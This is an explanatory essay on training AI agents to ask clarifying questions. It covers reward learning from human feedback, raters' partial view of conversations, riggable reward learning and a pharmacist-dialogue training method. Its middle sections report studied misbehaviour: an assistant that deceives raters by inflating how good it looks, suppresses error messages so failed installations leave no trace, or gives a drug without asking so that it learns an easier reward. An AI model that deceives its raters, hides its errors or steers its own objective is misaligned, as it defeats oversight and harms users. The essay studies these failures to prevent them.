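Human judgements can also introduce the error. Raters who compare single replies may undervalue a question because they don't see what it leads to. If raters do think ahead, training overvalues the question when it treats their judgement as a reward for the question itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare two next steps by their likely consequences, a standard method of learning rewards recovers the value function instead of the reward function. In the example with a wait of 15 steps, this leads to the worst policy whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.08 points.

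In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game using a reward learned from people, and the agent got to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues read this as a case of value mistaken for reward. They also imagine a program that treats compulsive habits. It earns reward each time a patient resists a habit for a minute, so it keeps setting one-minute exercises and never moves on to the longer ones that would cure the patient.

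One answer is to reward each action by how it compares with the best action available. The best action then earns zero and every other action loses points, so the agent can't build up reward by repeating a useful step. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bradley Knox and colleagues, who note that this reward leaves the best policy unchanged. In the same work, agents trained on a learned approximation of this reward did poorly.

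The proof about small shares of value covers only the three-situation example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work and expect few real reward functions to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### What raters can't see

People who judge conversations often know less about them than the agent did. A rater who reads "What size is that jacket?" and the reply "It's a medium" can't see how many jackets were in view or which one the customer meant. The rater also can't see what the answer would have been to a question the agent didn't ask.

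*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses training on human feedback when the rater sees only part of what happened. It assumes that the rater uses that part to form a belief about what happened, and prefers the conversation with the higher expected reward under that belief. Training then favours whatever looks best to the rater.

Suppose a dialogue agent receives the usual rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.1 for each question, and the rater can't tell ambiguous requests from clear ones. A trusting rater thinks an immediate answer is right 97 per cent of the time, and a sceptical rater thinks it is right 90 per cent of the time. Both accept that an answer given after a clarifying question is right.

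| Request | Assistant | Actual average reward | Trusting rater's estimate | Sceptical rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely jackets | Guesses | 0 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Two equally likely jackets | Asks, then answers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One jacket | Answers | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| One jacket | Asks, then answers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An assistant trained on feedback from a trusting rater learns never to ask clarifying questions, while one trained on feedback from a sceptical rater learns always to ask them. Neither learns to ask only when a request is ambiguous, even though the assistant can tell which requests are ambiguous.

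Lang and colleagues name both outcomes. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent leads the rater to overestimate it more than they would the best policy, and it looks better as a result. The silent assistant does this whenever it guesses wrong. In *overjustification*, the agent reduces the rater's underestimates but actually performs worse, as the other assistant does when it asks about a clear request to show how careful it is. They prove that at least one of these must be present if this kind of training leads to a policy that isn't truly the best and the best policy doesn't look best to the rater. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

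Two examples involve a software assistant whose rater reads only a log. In the first, the assistant can suppress error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace. If the rater doesn't suspect this strongly enough, the assistant learns to hide its errors. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater suspects that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to fill the log with details that nobody wants to read.

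#### Correcting for what raters miss

A rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing what happened. In the jacket example, a rater who knew that the assistant guesses between two jackets would estimate the guess's value at 0. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, though telling raters how often the agent has been right would bring them closer to it.

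Training could also account for the rater's limited view. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of their examples, using a simulated rater and giving the training program that rater's beliefs. Ordinary training didn't find the best policy in any of the four, while the corrected method found it in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback hadn't fully determined the reward.

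Even with a correct model of the rater, feedback can't reveal some facts. If two outcomes always look identical to the rater, feedback can reveal only their average value, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. For example, if a rater never learns which jacket the customer meant, their ratings can't show that a right guess is better than a wrong one.

Giving raters the missing fact is therefore more reliable. In tasks with a hidden variable, the reward function already has access to that fact, and a shop could ask customers later whether they got the right size. This is slower and more expensive, so Lang and colleagues mention combining a few fully informed judgements with many cheap ones. Their analysis simplifies people a good deal by assuming that raters calculate expected rewards over everything that might have happened, which nobody does in a complicated situation.

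### Steering the answers

So far we have treated the customer's wishes as fixed, even where raters couldn't see them. But an agent that learns its objective from people's answers may be able to influence those answers.

Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that has several candidate reward functions and learns from what happens which one is correct. If the agent's actions affect which function it ends up with, it may prefer the one that is easiest to satisfy. It can then choose an action that is worse than another available action under every candidate.

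A comment on the post gives the example of an agent that can either give a person heroin or first ask whether they want it. Its designers ensured that asking always earns 2 points more than acting without permission.

| What the agent does | Reward function it then learns | Reward for giving heroin | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives heroin and sees the person's pleasure | Heroin is good | **5** | 7 |
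| Asks, and the person says no | Heroin is bad | −1 | **1** |

Asking has the higher reward in both rows. But the agent correctly predicts that giving the drug will lead to the first reward function, where it earns 5, and that asking will lead to the second, where it earns 1. It therefore gives the drug without asking. The designers' bonus for asking doesn't prevent this, because the bonus is smaller than what the agent gains by changing the reward function.

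#### Conditions on the learning process

Armstrong excludes such behaviour by requiring that the agent's policy not affect the expected probability of any reward function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process that meets this kind of condition *unriggable*. The heroin example violates Armstrong's condition because the agent can make either reward function certain.

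An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the learning process is unriggable. Suppose half the customers want a warm jacket and half want a light one. The agent can ask a clear question, which customers answer correctly, or a confusing one, which leads every customer to give the opposite answer. It expects half the answers to be "warm" in either case, so the process is unriggable, but if it asks the confusing question it learns the wrong goal every time. The agent might gain from doing so if customers who want warm jackets tend to visit a branch that stocks only light ones, because they would then ask for the jackets in stock.

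*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* therefore describes a stronger condition. In an *uninfluenceable* process, the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can learn but not change. Assistance games usually have this structure. So do training tasks in which a program picks the customer's jacket before the conversation starts, because nothing the agent says can change the choice.

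This is hard to apply to people, who change their minds during a conversation. Designers would have to define in advance what counts as asking and whose answer counts. The 2020 paper also warns that a process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs, although designers may want to keep that ability so they can correct mistakes.

The commenter suggests a simpler fix, in which the agent chooses each action using its current estimate of the reward and updates the estimate only afterwards. This removes the reason to steer the answer, but an agent that ignores what it will learn also has no reason to ask. With two equally likely jackets, it would estimate a reward of 0 for guessing and −0.1 for asking, so it would guess. To value information without steering the answer, the agent has to expect the answer to change its beliefs while treating the customer's wish as already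 fixed.

These arguments are theoretical. Most of the question-asking agents described so far train on a fixed reward function, so they can misread a customer's wishes but can't change what earns them reward. The problem would matter more in practice for an agent that keeps learning from customers' reactions after release.

### Inferring the objective from experts

Designers could also take the objective from people who already ask good questions. *Grounded in Reality* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with Learn-to-Ask, a method from Alibaba for training on records of real conversations without a simulated user. The paper's public dataset contains 2,000 dialogues in which a pharmacist questions a patient.

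The method stops each conversation at every turn and uses the rest of the record to work out what the pharmacist was trying to do:

1. A language model reads what came later and lists the important new facts that the pharmacist obtained.
2. If the list is empty, the right decision at this point was to stop. Otherwise it was to continue.
3. The agent in training reads only the conversation up to this point. It writes a question and decides whether to continue or stop.
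4. A second prompt has a language model grade the question. It gets 1 if it targets a fact on the list, 0.5 if it is relevant but imprecise, and 0 if it is irrelevant.

The reward combines the two judgements:

reward = decision × (1 + β × question grade) + adjustment for format and length

The decision to ask or stop scores 1 if it matches the pharmacist's and 0 if it doesn't, and β sets the weight given to the question. Suppose β is 1 and the adjustment is zero. If the pharmacist still had facts to collect at that point, a precise question scores 2, an irrelevant one scores 1, and stopping scores 0. If the pharmacist had finished, stopping scores 1 and continuing scores 0. The designers don't need to set a penalty for asking questions, because the pharmacists' behaviour determines how many are enough.

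#### Results on recorded conversations

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,600 of the dialogues and tested it on the other 400.

| Training | Questions that precisely target a needed fact | Continues when it should | Stops when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 98% | 16% |
| Copying the pharmacist's next message | 8% | 94% | 74% |
| Preferring the pharmacist's message to a poor one | 5% | 94% | 36% |
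| Reward for questions only | 34% | 100% | 2% |
| Reward for decisions only | 19% | 96% | 87% |
| Both rewards | 41% | 94% | 93% |

The untrained model rarely stopped, and rewarding only its questions made it stop even less often. Training it to copy the pharmacists taught it when to stop but not what to ask. Wei and colleagues explain that two experts may collect the same facts in a different order, so a model that copies one message at a time learns one order and handles others badly. Training with both rewards also improved a model with 32 billion parameters, raising its scores from 13 to 37 per cent for precise questions and from 52 to 88 per cent for stopping.

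These figures measure agreement with the pharmacists at single points in recorded conversations. No patient answered the agent's own questions, so the test can't show whether a whole conversation would go well. The same 32-billion-parameter model also served as reader and grader, and the agent may have learned to satisfy that model's particular judgement. Wei and colleagues tried to limit this by adjusting the reader's and grader's instructions to match a small set of human judgements.

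#### In use

The company then used the larger model in an online service that asks people about their symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. It trained on more than 100 times as much data. In a four-week trial, the model gathered complete information 93 per cent of the time, and 88 per cent of its questions were good by the company's measures.

Wei and colleagues also report that conversations led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as in a service staffed by people. They describe the results as better than those of human experts in the paper's abstract, but as comparable in its conclusion. The comparison uses older records of the human service, so differences in customers or products could explain part of the gap. The trial included a comparison group served by the company's previous model, but they report no results for that group. Purchases are also a doubtful measure of good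 advice, since some people with symptoms should see a doctor instead of buying medicine.

#### What the agent inherits

The reward treats the pharmacists' habits as correct. Wei and colleagues note that these experts liked to be brief and tended to finish in three to five turns, and that the model inherited this preference. If a hurried pharmacist forgot to ask about allergies, the conversation is still recorded as ready to end, so an agent that asks about them at that point is marked wrong and earns no reward. The method learns only from conversations that reached their goal, but this does not remove all such conversations, because a pharmacist can recommend a suitable medicine without asking about allergies if the patient happens to have none.

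Routine questions are also hard to reward correctly. Medical staff often ask about pregnancy before they recommend a medicine. Wei and colleagues try to keep such general facts off the list of rewarded facts, because an agent that earned reward for them might ask about pregnancy in every conversation. But this also removes the reward for a question that some patients need.

One proposal is to subtract reward when a conversation ends without the agent asking an essential safety question, even if the human expert left it out. Designers would then have to decide for themselves which questions are essential and how large the penalty should be.
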